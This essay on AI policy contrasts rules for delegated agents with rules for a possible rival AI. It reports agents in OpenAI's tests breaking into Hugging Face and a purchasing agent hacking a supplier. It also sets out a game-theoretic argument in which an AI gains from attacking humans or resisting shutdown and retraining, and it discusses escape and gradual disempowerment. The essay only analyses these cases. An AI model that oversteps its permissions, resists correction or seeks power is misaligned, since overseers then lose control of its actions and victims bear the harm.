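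Stopping a rival is also much harder than stopping a delegate. People can stop a purchasing agent by cancelling its credential, even if the program keeps running. To stop a rival, they would have to cut off all the computing power it had found, and it might resist, since it can't achieve its aims once it is switched off. Using a stop button successfully on even a thousand purchasing agents is therefore weak evidence that it would work on a system with a reason to resist.

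Ordinary controls also help against a hostile system. A company that has lost track of its purchasing agents is unlikely to notice a dangerous one among them, and tight permissions limit what any system can do. Measures strong enough for a hostile system would also work on a careless one, but few firms would pay for them to protect a $500 budget.

### Where liability stops working

Liability is much less useful against a rival, because the threat of damages makes people careful only if someone can control the system and pay for the harm it does.

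Suppose a small company has $1 million and runs an agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $2 billion of damage. The expected harm is $2 million, so a safeguard that removed the risk for $100,000 would be well worth buying. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $1,000, and it saves money by skipping the safeguard. A court could find it negligent afterwards, but the victims would get at most $1 million between them. Compulsory insurance would help, up to the amount insured.

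Being able to pay damages isn't enough either, because an owner who can't influence what an agent does can take no precaution except not using it. A developer that can't control a model can still decide not to release it, and the prospect of paying large damages gives it a reason to hold back. Once a system is running on computers that its developer can't reach, the threat of damages comes too late. Threatening the system itself would be pointless under present law, since it owns nothing that a court could take.

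These limits on liability matter because, according to Ramakrishnan, tort law (under which people sue over injuries) will probably be the main law governing the most advanced AI for as long as regulation in advance remains weak.

### When a delegate does what nobody asked

Some cases fall under both kinds of policy. A purchasing agent that breaks into a supplier's ordering system to stay within its budget is still the firm's delegate, but it is also using the kind of unwanted method people fear from a rival.

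*Acting with AI* (2026) explains that tort law struggles here because the user didn't fully choose the route to the harm and the developer didn't specifically foresee it. The paper distinguishes "autonomous drift" from the use of AI as a pure tool, which ordinary product law can handle. Another category covers plans that a user and an AI make together, and for these the paper adapts the test of how far a client controls an independent contractor.

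*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as a significant action by an AI agent that breaches its operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. One example it gives is unauthorised payments. A large enough overspend by a shopping agent would therefore be the same type of incident as the escape of an AI rival to humanity, though much milder.

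Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI at first saw the break-in as mainly a security problem and later attributed it to misalignment, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. Many headlines called the agent "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*.

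OpenAI and Woodward could both be right, because an agent can pursue the task its operator set by means the operator would have forbidden. Policymakers don't need to choose between their descriptions. In either case, the victim of a break-in needs compensation, and the developer needs to find out whether the agent would cause more harm with a bigger task and fewer limits.

### Whom people blame

Judges and juries often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how people make such judgments in five online experiments in Britain and the United States. Participants read a story in which someone's use of an AI system ended with hacked bank accounts and lost money. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well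 it could have foreseen the result. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without that party's involvement.

In the first experiment, 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking. On average, they rated the AI 80.4 and the user 42.2 for causing the loss. For blame, they rated the AI 78.4 and the user 45.

The second experiment, with 159 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. Each participant read one of three versions:

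| What happened | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI decided to seek money and influence, and chose hacking | 48.0 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants clearly distinguished misuse by a person from misbehaviour by an AI, but they hardly distinguished a delegate that chose criminal means from an AI that had started to seek power for itself. The causal ratings for those last two versions didn't differ significantly. Policymakers who care about that distinction can't assume the public will make it.

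The third experiment swapped the roles: the AI gave the orders and a human did the hacking. This experiment and the remaining two each recruited 160 people. When the AI asked only for money and the human chose to hack, participants gave the human a causal rating above 90 and the AI one below 30. When the AI ordered the hacking, the ratings were about 83 for the human and about 56 for the AI. People thus held the human more responsible for obeying a criminal order than they had held the AI for obeying the same one.

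The fourth experiment added a developer who had ignored safety test results or failed to run any tests. Participants gave the developer a large share of the causal responsibility. Their ratings of the user fell, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

In the fifth, the researchers divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the model scored 68.7 as a cause, the tool 78.4 and the user 25. The user's score was about half the 50.9 that users scored when the story described a single AI system.

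That last result should worry anyone who sues over an agent's actions, because a defendant might seem less responsible simply by describing its software as several components. The ratings also help explain why California stopped defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously, since a jury might well find that argument persuasive. But all five experiments used versions of the same hacking story, which made clear who had done what. Real jurors would hear disputed evidence and instructions on the law, and their verdict could require someone to pay damages.

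### Dog law for AI agents

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, sort AI agents by how dangerous and how "domesticated" they are, which depends on whether a person or organisation answers for them. They base the scheme on the difference between a Pomeranian, whose owner can be sued if it bites someone, and a wolf, which has no owner to sue.

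| Class | Risk | Does anyone answer for it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a customer wrong information about fares |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A hospital system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first |
| Fox | Low | No | An agent that spread false rumours about someone who had rejected its computer code |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent with no clear owner that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

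Weinstock gives most of these examples in *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (Harvard Gazette, 2026). Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026) gives the hospital example and describes the scheme's roots in medieval English law, which treated most domesticated dogs as safe and regulated dangerous ones through their owners. People tolerated foxes and set out to eliminate wolves.

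Somebody always starts an AI agent, but Weinstock suggests two ways one could still be a wolf. A task might pass through thousands of layers of agents until nobody could trace the harm to the person who began it. Or somebody might set an agent running and forget about it, which would make it more like a stray dog.

Websites could apply different rules to different classes of agent. A bank could turn away any agent that doesn't identify its owner, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy. The scheme's main strength is separating danger from accountability. A military system may be extremely dangerous, but if an army clearly owns it, there is somebody to regulate.

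The weak point in Farrar's argument is the idea of domestication, which covers both whether someone answers for a system and whether anyone can control it. Someone can answer for a system that nobody can control. Farrar treats the July break-in at Hugging Face as a wolf case, but OpenAI was running the agents and people knew whom to hold responsible, so a pit bull that had slipped its lead would be a closer comparison.

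Software can also change class more easily than an animal can, since new permissions could move an agent into a more dangerous class in an afternoon. A wolf in this scheme need not be a rival to humanity, because a program that steals cryptocurrency may have no prospect of taking control of anything else. A rival that was biding its time, meanwhile, would probably wear a collar and behave well.

Weinstock hopes to domesticate uncontrolled AI systems. Wolves are said to have become dogs by behaving well at the edge of villages in return for food. He thinks the law might similarly encourage AI systems to follow human rules, perhaps by giving them a status like a corporation's so that they could sue and be sued.

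### Contracts and property for AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein develop that idea into a plan for avoiding war between humans and AI. They would give capable AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, which companies already have. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AI can feel anything. It applies to AI systems that have roughly human ability and aims that conflict with people's, and that are strong enough to be dangerous but could still lose a fight with humans.

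The proposal combines the two kinds of policy because it would use commercial law to deal with a possible rival. An AI system that sold its work to buy computing time for its own projects would be nobody's delegate, but an ordinary court could hear its contract disputes.

Salib and Goldstein begin with a game in which humans and AI each decide whether to attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack includes switching the AI off or retraining it to have different aims. An AI attack means taking power from humans for good. The payoffs are in made-up units:

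| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI does better by attacking, whatever the humans do. If they attack, attacking gets it 1,000 instead of 0. If they leave it alone, attacking gets it 5,000 instead of 3,000. The same is true for the humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein think current law would create one, because developers own their AIs and have good reason to replace any system whose aims differ from theirs.

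Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, since it already expects people to switch it off. A ban on deleting AI might help a little. Suppose people could still make the AI work for them but had to treat it better, so that it got 1,500 for obeying and they got 3,500. The AI would then do better by obeying than by fighting, which gets it 1,000, and people would do better than the 3,000 they get from leaving it alone.

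That peace would be fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division could satisfy both sides, because the AI would need more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000. The AI might also doubt that people would keep a promise that required them to give up so much.

Trade is more promising because it creates something to share. Suppose a seller values an item at 1, a buyer values it at 6, and they agree on a price of 3. The seller gains 2 and the buyer gains 3. But either might take the other's half of the bargain and disappear unless they have an enforceable contract. Such contracts could let humans and AI make the same sort of deal, such as a vaccine design in return for computing time.

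A gain of 3 looks trivial beside 5,000, but an attack can happen only once and trade can continue:

3 × 1,667 = 5,001

After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than it could have won by attacking at the start. Humans and AI couldn't get the same result by signing a single peace contract, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Small deals are easier to enforce, and each side has a reason to keep the other around for the next one.

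### Would trade keep the peace?

The calculation treats a deal in the distant future as being worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for impatience would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but that is true only if the impatience is slight. If each deal is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 needed. A one-in-a-thousand chance after each deal that trade will end has much the same effect. Bigger gains from each deal would solve the problem, but both sides have to expect trade to stay profitable for a long time.

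They also have to trust each other. Even with trade, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Suppose peaceful trade would eventually be worth 10,000 to each side, and call the chance that humans will keep the peace *p*. The AI should trade if

10,000*p* > 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*)

This holds whenever *p* is more than one in six, but if trade is worth only 5,001, *p* has to be about 99.9 per cent. Salib and Goldstein think that granting rights would itself build trust by showing that people intended to trade.

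Some evidence suggests that trade makes people less violent. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. But trade between human groups has often failed to prevent war. Britain and Germany, for example, were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

People would also need something to sell to an AI that was better than them at everything. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could sell their labor, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour might be able to do her own taxes in half an hour, but she'd save money by paying an accountant $300 to do them, since she could earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so it could use all its chips for whatever it valued most. This wouldn't work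 if the AI were short of energy, which people need too. It might then do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

Owning property could also make AI more dangerous, because a system might trade peacefully until it was rich enough to win a conflict with humans easily. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AI systems would have to keep records of how they used computing power, and could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve themselves without human oversight. People should also keep some means of fighting back, since even an unreliable off-switch would make it riskier for an AI to attack.

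Salib and Goldstein argue that, for AI of this middling strength, rights would at worst delay a conflict that was coming anyway. But this assumes that both sides would attack if AI had no rights. If better controls or alignment could have prevented the conflict, giving a misaligned AI property would create a danger for no benefit. It would therefore be safer to wait for good evidence about its aims, if there is time. For AI so powerful that it would lose almost nothing by attacking, they concede that humans would die with or without AI rights.

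Some experts worry that giving AIs rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that the law often has to balance one party's rights against another's, and could use due process to do so here. Without rights, a shutdown would need less paperwork, but an AI that people could delete whenever they liked would have less reason to cooperate. However, a hearing would be of little use against a system that could escape before the hearing began.

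*Against Coercion* (2026) would go further and give AI inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computing it needs to exist. It considers the objection that a superintelligence might accept such a bargain only while it was the safest option. It answers in part that AI systems would also need the bargain to protect them from one another. That could give them a reason to respect each other's property, but not necessarily ours.

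For any of these plans to work, states such as Idaho that deny AI legal personhood would have to change their laws, and companies would have to find it worthwhile to build systems whose earnings they didn't own. *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an AXRP interview with a co-author of the proposal, covers this commercial problem.

### Losing influence without a revolt

Salib and Goldstein want to prevent a violent conflict. In the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argue that humans could lose control of their future without such a conflict, even if no AI rebelled or deceived anyone. People would keep handing tasks to AIs, for good reasons, until their own wishes no longer had much effect.

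The argument starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives ordinary people influence beyond their votes. A government that needs the public's cooperation has to keep the public reasonably content. If AI did most of the work, much of this influence would disappear, even if nobody intended that.

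Competition would make the process hard to resist. Maria's firm might first let an agent buy office supplies, then choose suppliers, and later set budgets. If the agent did these jobs faster and more cheaply than people, a competitor that kept people in charge would lose business. Even if each firm made a sensible decision, most people could end up with less say over the economy.

The effects could also reinforce one another. As wages became a smaller part of the economy, a government might come to depend on taxes from a few AI companies and pay more attention to them than to voters. Those companies could then press for laws that allowed more automation. In some oil-rich states, the government already needs little tax from its citizens and can neglect their wishes.

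Rules for delegated agents might not reveal any of this. Every agent could have a valid credential, an identifiable principal and a complete audit trail, and courts could know whom to hold liable for a bad order. Tests for deception or power-seeking might also find nothing, because each agent could be doing what its principal wanted.

One reply is that people would still own the companies and could still vote. They could tax the income from AI and share it out, and loyal AI advisers could warn them if they were losing influence. On this view, a principal who dislikes the result can give the agent different instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect people and institutions to go on deciding how much power AI systems get.

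The argument in "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al.) holds even if everyone can change the instructions they give their own AI agents, because one person's change achieves so little. A fishing crew that catches less to save the stock loses income while other crews take the fish, and a firm that gives up its agents may similarly lose income to competitors that keep theirs. The usual solution is a rule that binds everyone, but making one requires a government that still listens to the public.

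A more sceptical reply is that somebody would still own the AI and give it orders. The danger would then be a small group of humans gaining power over the rest, an old problem with familiar remedies such as taxes and competition law. This seems right for the early stages, but it is less reassuring if competition with one another forces even the owners to leave most decisions to AI.

Others might accept the outcome if AI gained its influence through lawful, voluntary trade, though such trade can still leave people badly off. If AI systems could own property and outbid farmers for land, food might become unaffordable without anyone breaking a contract. Salib and Goldstein's remedy for violent conflict could therefore speed up a peaceful loss of human influence. They would answer that trade with AI could make humans immensely wealthy. That may be true, but wealthy people who were no longer needed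 would depend on others continuing to respect their property.

Kulveit and his co-authors want governments to watch for the problem by tracking measures such as the share of national income that goes to workers. A fall in that share would be an ambiguous warning. It could mean that most people were losing their influence, or that they owned stock in AI companies and had happily stopped working.

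## How can a reader tell which meaning a policy uses?

Because the same rule can serve either kind of policy, a reader has to work out what it is for. Five questions help with that. They are an informal reading aid with no official standing:

1. For whom does the system act?
2. What failure does the rule guard against?
3. Who must answer for that failure?
4. Which systems does the rule cover?
5. Would the rule still be necessary if the AI always did what its principal wanted?

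Some rules concern both delegates and rivals, and some concern neither. A limit on a data centre's water use, for example, is AI policy in a broad sense, but it could be the same under any view of what AI is.

The best sign that a system acts for someone is that this person could withdraw its authority. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, sorts agents by whether anyone holds a "mandate" over them, a revocable authorisation that sets out what the agent may do on the holder's behalf. Owning an agent is different from holding a mandate over it. A software vendor might run a firm's purchasing agent and be able to switch it off, but only the firm could end its authority to buy. Ferreira calls an agent without a mandate autonomous, and his example is a program that learns a game by playing against itself, so an autonomous agent in his sense is not necessarily a rival to humanity.

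Rules for delegates and rules for rivals both tend to place duties on companies, but a reader can often tell them apart by what the duty requires. A duty to refund customers depends on somebody being able to pay for a failure afterwards, while a duty to prevent the failure may exist because nobody could pay for it. Rules for delegates also usually cover systems based on their use, such as making payments, while rules for rivals cover them based on what they are capable of.

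Three invented provisions show how the questions work:

- **Spending limit:** A shopping agent must ask its user before it spends more than $500 in a day.
- **Training threshold:** To keep humans in control of AI, a developer must stop training a model once it can do a month of AI research unaided, and may resume only with an inspector's permission.
- **Incident reports:** A company must tell the government within three days if its AI system contributes to a death or to more than $1 million of damage.

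| Question | Spending limit | Training threshold | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| For whom does the system act? | The shopper | No customer yet | Anyone or nobody |
| What failure does the rule guard against? | An unwanted bill | Loss of control | Any serious harm |
| Who must answer for it? | The company that provides the agent | The developer | The company whose system was involved |
| Which systems does it cover? | Agents that can pay, however simple | Very capable models, whatever their use | All AI systems |
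| Would it still be necessary if the AI always did what its principal wanted? | Much less | Much less | Yes |
| Which meaning does it use? | Delegated agent | Rival AI | Both |

Neither the spending limit nor the training threshold would be needed if agents were perfectly obedient, because overspending and rebellion are both failures to do what the principal wanted. Asking about obedience therefore doesn't distinguish the two rules, which differ only in the kind of failure they address. The question is more useful when a rule would still be needed. For example, even a perfectly obedient agent might have to tell suppliers whom it was buying for, because they need to know where to send the bill. Fear of disobedient AI can't be the only reason for such a rule, but fear of losing control could be, since people might gradually lose their influence to agents that did everything their principals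 asked.

### What official definitions leave out

A policy's definition of "agent" seems the obvious place to look for answers. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, examined eleven documents and found fault with the definitions in all of them. Most came from public bodies, such as NIST and Britain's data protection regulator, but the eleven also include an academic working paper on AI that obeys treaties and a press release from the Bank of Singapore. For Singapore's government, Osmond and Jego used its general AI framework from 2020, not the one for agents that it had published two months before their paper. They compared the definitions with technical documentation from six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and identified four types of error:

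| Type of error | Example | Osmond and Jego's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | New South Wales describes agents that "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn" | The model only predicts text, and the developer's choices determine what it can do |
| Architectural conflation | The European Data Protection Supervisor reserves "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents | A single model with access to a live database can be highly agentic |
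| Levels of autonomy | The EU AI Act refers to "varying levels of autonomy" | An agent differs from a chatbot in kind, not in degree |
| Learning and memory | The Bank of Singapore describes a system that improves "through memory and learning" | The model stays the same, while other software stores text and feeds it back in |

The objection about memory matters in practice because, if a law required a new certificate whenever an agent "learned", a company might have to recertify a model that hadn't changed. But Osmond and Jego overstate the objection, because stored text can change what an agent does. A purchasing agent with a note on file that Maria approves of expensive toner will shop differently from one without it.

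The supposed mistake about several agents may just be a difference in vocabulary. A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, uses "AI agent" for a single system and "agentic AI" for several that work together. The post summarises the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). This usage is harmless unless a law covers only "agentic AI" and so leaves out a single powerful agent.

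Osmond and Jego's weakest charge is anthropomorphism. They define an agentic system as one that pursues goals by "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions", yet perceiving and planning are among the verbs they object to in the New South Wales guidance. They also claim that an agent's behaviour is "strictly bounded" by its instructions, its permissions and the software around it. Less than four months later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Osmond and Jego could reply that OpenAI should have restricted the agents better. That may be true, but it would mean that written instructions do not strictly bound an agent's behaviour.

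They blame the errors mainly on a lack of engineers among the people who draft such documents. That explanation fits NIST poorly, because NIST employs many engineers.

### Is autonomy a matter of degree?

Osmond and Jego's most disputed claim is that "levels of autonomy" are a fallacy. A chatbot produces an answer and stops, while an agent repeats a loop until the task is finished. In each round, the model writes an instruction, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. Osmond and Jego think the loop makes an agent a different kind of system, and that regulators miss this when they put chatbots and agents on one scale.

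Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rely on such scales. They rate agents from 0 to 5 on four of them. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction or control, usually from a principal. Efficacy combines how much the agent can change with where it operates, since a small change in the physical world may matter more than a large one in a simulation. Goal complexity runs from having no goal to generating new goals without limit, and generality from no useful ability to the full range of human mental tasks. They rate four systems as examples:

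| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude get the same rating for autonomy, but AlphaGo can affect only a simulated board. A Waymo car needs little supervision and could kill someone, but it can only drive. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want governments to use such profiles to match safeguards to each system. An agent with little autonomy might need only an occasional review, while a highly autonomous one might need constant monitoring and a way for people to override it.

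Suppose Maria's firm has two purchasing agents that run in identical loops. One asks her to confirm every order, and the other asks only about orders above $400. Defining autonomy by the loop alone would make them equally autonomous, despite this difference in how much Maria supervises them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a range from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that need none. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes one research agent at five levels of autonomy, where its abilities and the request stay the same and only the user's role changes.

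Osmond and Jego come close to conceding that autonomy comes in degrees. They define it as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the resulting action, and a developer can require that step for some actions but not others. They also warn that regulators are neglecting "Level 3" agents, a warning that relies on sorting agents into levels.

However, they are right that the loop matters. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves allow for "phase shifts" when developers add tools, reasoning or memory to a model. Foster's *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes a continuum from programs that follow a fixed procedure to agents that work out what to do as they go. Inspectors can't examine an agent's plan before anyone uses the agent, as they can with a fixed procedure, because the agent hasn't made the plan yet.

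A system therefore either runs in a loop or doesn't, but its autonomy, meaning how much it may do in the loop without asking, is a matter of degree. A law could cover systems that run in a loop and use their degree of autonomy to decide how strictly to treat them.

### Whom the agent serves

Neither scheme by itself shows whom an agent serves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel refer to "the principal" at almost every level of autonomy, but none of their scales covers who that is or whether the agent is loyal. If Maria's purchasing agent began secretly favouring one supplier, its four ratings would stay the same. An agent that generates its own goals gets the top rating for goal complexity, but that wouldn't prove it was a rival, because a firm might want an agent to set its own sales targets. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that full autonomy means the principal loses control, but the agent could still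 be trying to serve the principal.

Osmond and Jego's proposed definition has the same gap. Their agent acts with little human intervention "once objectives are set", but they don't specify who sets them. New Zealand's business ministry does better in a definition they criticise, which describes agentic AI as performing tasks "on behalf of a user or another system". Osmond and Jego quote this and object to the ministry's claim that the software designs its own workflow, but they don't comment on the part about the user.

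Foster explains why technical schemes tend to omit the principal. He defines an agent by its goals, its way of choosing actions, its memory and its connection to its environment. He deliberately leaves out authority because it belongs to the relationship between agent and principal, not to the agent's internal state. An agent may be able to delete a database without having permission. An inspector who read every line of the purchasing agent's code would still need to see its credential to know it was buying for Maria's firm.

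Scholars of AI governance divide along similar lines. Raji and Bashir reviewed 21 articles and found two main approaches, one that treats agents as systems pursuing goals autonomously and one that treats them as acting for a principal. They put Singapore's 2026 framework for agents in the first group. That seems only half right, because the framework describes agents as working towards a "user-defined goal", and a user who defines the goal looks very much like a principal.

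### Buying an "agent"

Vague definitions also cause trouble for governments that buy AI. *Lost in Definition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, compares how technology and consulting firms describe agents. Of the seven features it looks for, autonomy is the only one every firm requires, and the firms disagree about what counts as autonomous. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey suggests that a customer service chatbot is a rudimentary agent.

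The CSIS researchers expect three problems to follow. Vendors can call simple automation an "agent" to charge more for it, or call a powerful system an "assistant" to avoid scrutiny, which makes it hard to set standard tests. A defence department that asks for "agentic capabilities" may get little more than a chatbot, or a system with more autonomy than it realised. And officials may not know which safety and legal reviews a system needs. The researchers want buyers to record, among other things, where a system fits into an organisation's work, what it may do without approval, and who is responsible when it acts.

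This comes much closer to identifying the principal than a rating of the software does, but it assumes that the principal is the military or another organisation that deploys the system. The paper is about delegated agents, although it mentions a "combat-ready swarm", which sounds like a rival to humanity. The researchers mainly fear a system that carries out its task perfectly after the situation has changed. They also worry that staff officers won't know whether they or the software are to blame for a bad plan, which could happen even if the software did exactly what its commanders wanted.

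### Four faulty inferences

Readers can misread a policy if they assume that a word it uses shows a belief about AI, that a measure shows the reason behind it, that one office's view is the whole government's, or that a rule about today's products is a forecast.

A reader can infer little from the word "agent" about what the people who use it believe. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999), for example, uses "electronic agent" for what its official comments call a tool with "no independent volition of its own". Singapore's 2020 framework describes some AI systems as having "full control", meaning that no human can override their decisions. Osmond and Jego misread the phrase as crediting the machine with something like human control. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's definition, in which agents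 work "on your behalf", with Anthropic's, in which models "direct their own processes". This difference in wording is too little evidence to conclude that Anthropic expects its products to work for themselves.

What a policy requires is equally weak evidence of its purpose. Osmond and Jego recommend sandboxes because they want developers to control which data an agent can reach. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention safety researchers who worry that very capable agents could escape from similar "boxes". A regulation that only required a sandbox could serve either purpose. The invented training threshold would also be ambiguous without its opening words about human control. A government might impose it to stop one company from dominating the market, or to keep dangerous tools away from criminals. Preambles, legislative debates and definitions of harm are better guides to a rule's purpose than what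 it requires.

A description of agents published by one office may not be its government's official position. The EU AI Act, which is binding, doesn't define agents separately, but its definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover both a purchasing agent and a program that recommends films. The European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Commission have each published a description of agentic AI that requires several agents, but neither description is law. A reader who took either as the EU's position would wrongly conclude that a single agent falls outside its rules. The OECD post carries a disclaimer that the opinions in it don't necessarily reflect the official views of the organisation or its member countries.

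A rule about current products is also not a prediction about future ones. The 1999 act's drafters regulated the preset programs of their time, but thought it conceivable that autonomous ones would arrive "within the useful life of this Act". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, the act applies to purchases by today's AI agents. Singapore had to revise its framework for agents much sooner. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update on 20 May, four months after the launch, added practices and case studies on topics such as multi-agent systems and agents from outside suppliers.

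## Which meaning have governments adopted?

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, that requires federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". AI safety researchers already used "superintelligence" for the kind of AI they fear most. The order concerns neither delegates nor rivals, although its vocabulary suggests that the United States government expects machines to outgrow people. Less prominent documents are a better guide to what American officials think.

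### What the order renames

Agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term. Maria's purchasing agent is therefore now an SI agent rather than an AI agent in federal guidance, though its abilities haven't changed.

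The order applies the new name to everything that already counts as AI under federal law (15 U.S.C. § 9401). That law defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", a definition that includes a program that recommends films.

Most of the five questions have no answer here, because the order doesn't regulate how any system behaves. It involves no principal and no failure for anyone to answer for. It covers every AI system, and a naming rule is equally necessary whether or not AI follows instructions.

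The definition of artificial intelligence that Congress adopted in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 probably covers rivals as well as delegates. The test is whether a system can work towards "human-defined objectives", and a rival that had stopped doing so would presumably still be able to. The phrase may seem to favour delegates, since a rival pursues aims that nobody gave it, but Congress adopted it long before companies sold shopping agents.

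The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of SI. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* adds that he had to consider changing references to AI in existing statutes and recommend any further executive action. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), a Newsweek report of 6 December, still quotes the old definition and mentions no replacement. Kratsios may have submitted a proposal that the White House hasn't published, so it is unclear whether he met the deadline.

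A new definition would be much better evidence than a new name. If Kratsios proposed reserving "SI" for systems that outperform experts in nearly every field, that definition would give federal law a category for the kind of AI that safety researchers fear. Readers would still have to check what the category was for, because Congress could use it to award research grants.

Wiley expects the proposal to build on Kratsios's speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Kratsios praised the economic and scientific promise of SI and argued against new international bodies that might constrain innovation. He also described American work on testing models, coordinating cybersecurity and prosecuting harmful uses. A definition based on that speech would probably serve industrial policy first.

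### How far officials use the new name

Giella finds that officials have mostly complied, but that both terms appear on the websites of major agencies. The State Department calls Pax Silica, a project to strengthen the AI supply chain, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then uses "AI" four times further down the page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names.

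Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026) summarises more examples. The immigration enforcement agency asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for detention centres. The National Institutes of Health put up banners warning visitors that they might see both terms. The Pentagon announced a project in the old language the day after the order. The Federal Trade Commission mistakenly wrote "superintelligence" as one word in a press release. The government's two-word term covers all AI, while researchers use the one-word term for a hypothetical kind. Newsweek made the same mistake in a headline.

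The State Department has been more careful than most. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes a cable that extends the new wording to emails, speeches and job titles but leaves legal language and historical records unchanged.

Some officials seem to expect people to say "super intelligence", or "SI", instead of "AI". Trump has called people who keep using the old term "the enemy". On 13 November, with every flight in the country grounded, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether an AI error could be responsible. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," he replied, then added that he couldn't rule anything out. Hendrix (2026), who recounts the exchange in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, thinks Mullin may have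 been half joking.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from the state, objected on different grounds, in effect defending the technical meaning of "superintelligence". He promised that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for a leading model that had reached superintelligence or come close to it. When Trump announced the name, Croxton (2026) had pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that it was already a term of art.

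Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that American documents would switch to the term "Super Intelligence". The next day, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence. Their ban would cover even spam filters if the word is used as the president uses it, whereas researchers use it for something that might not exist yet.

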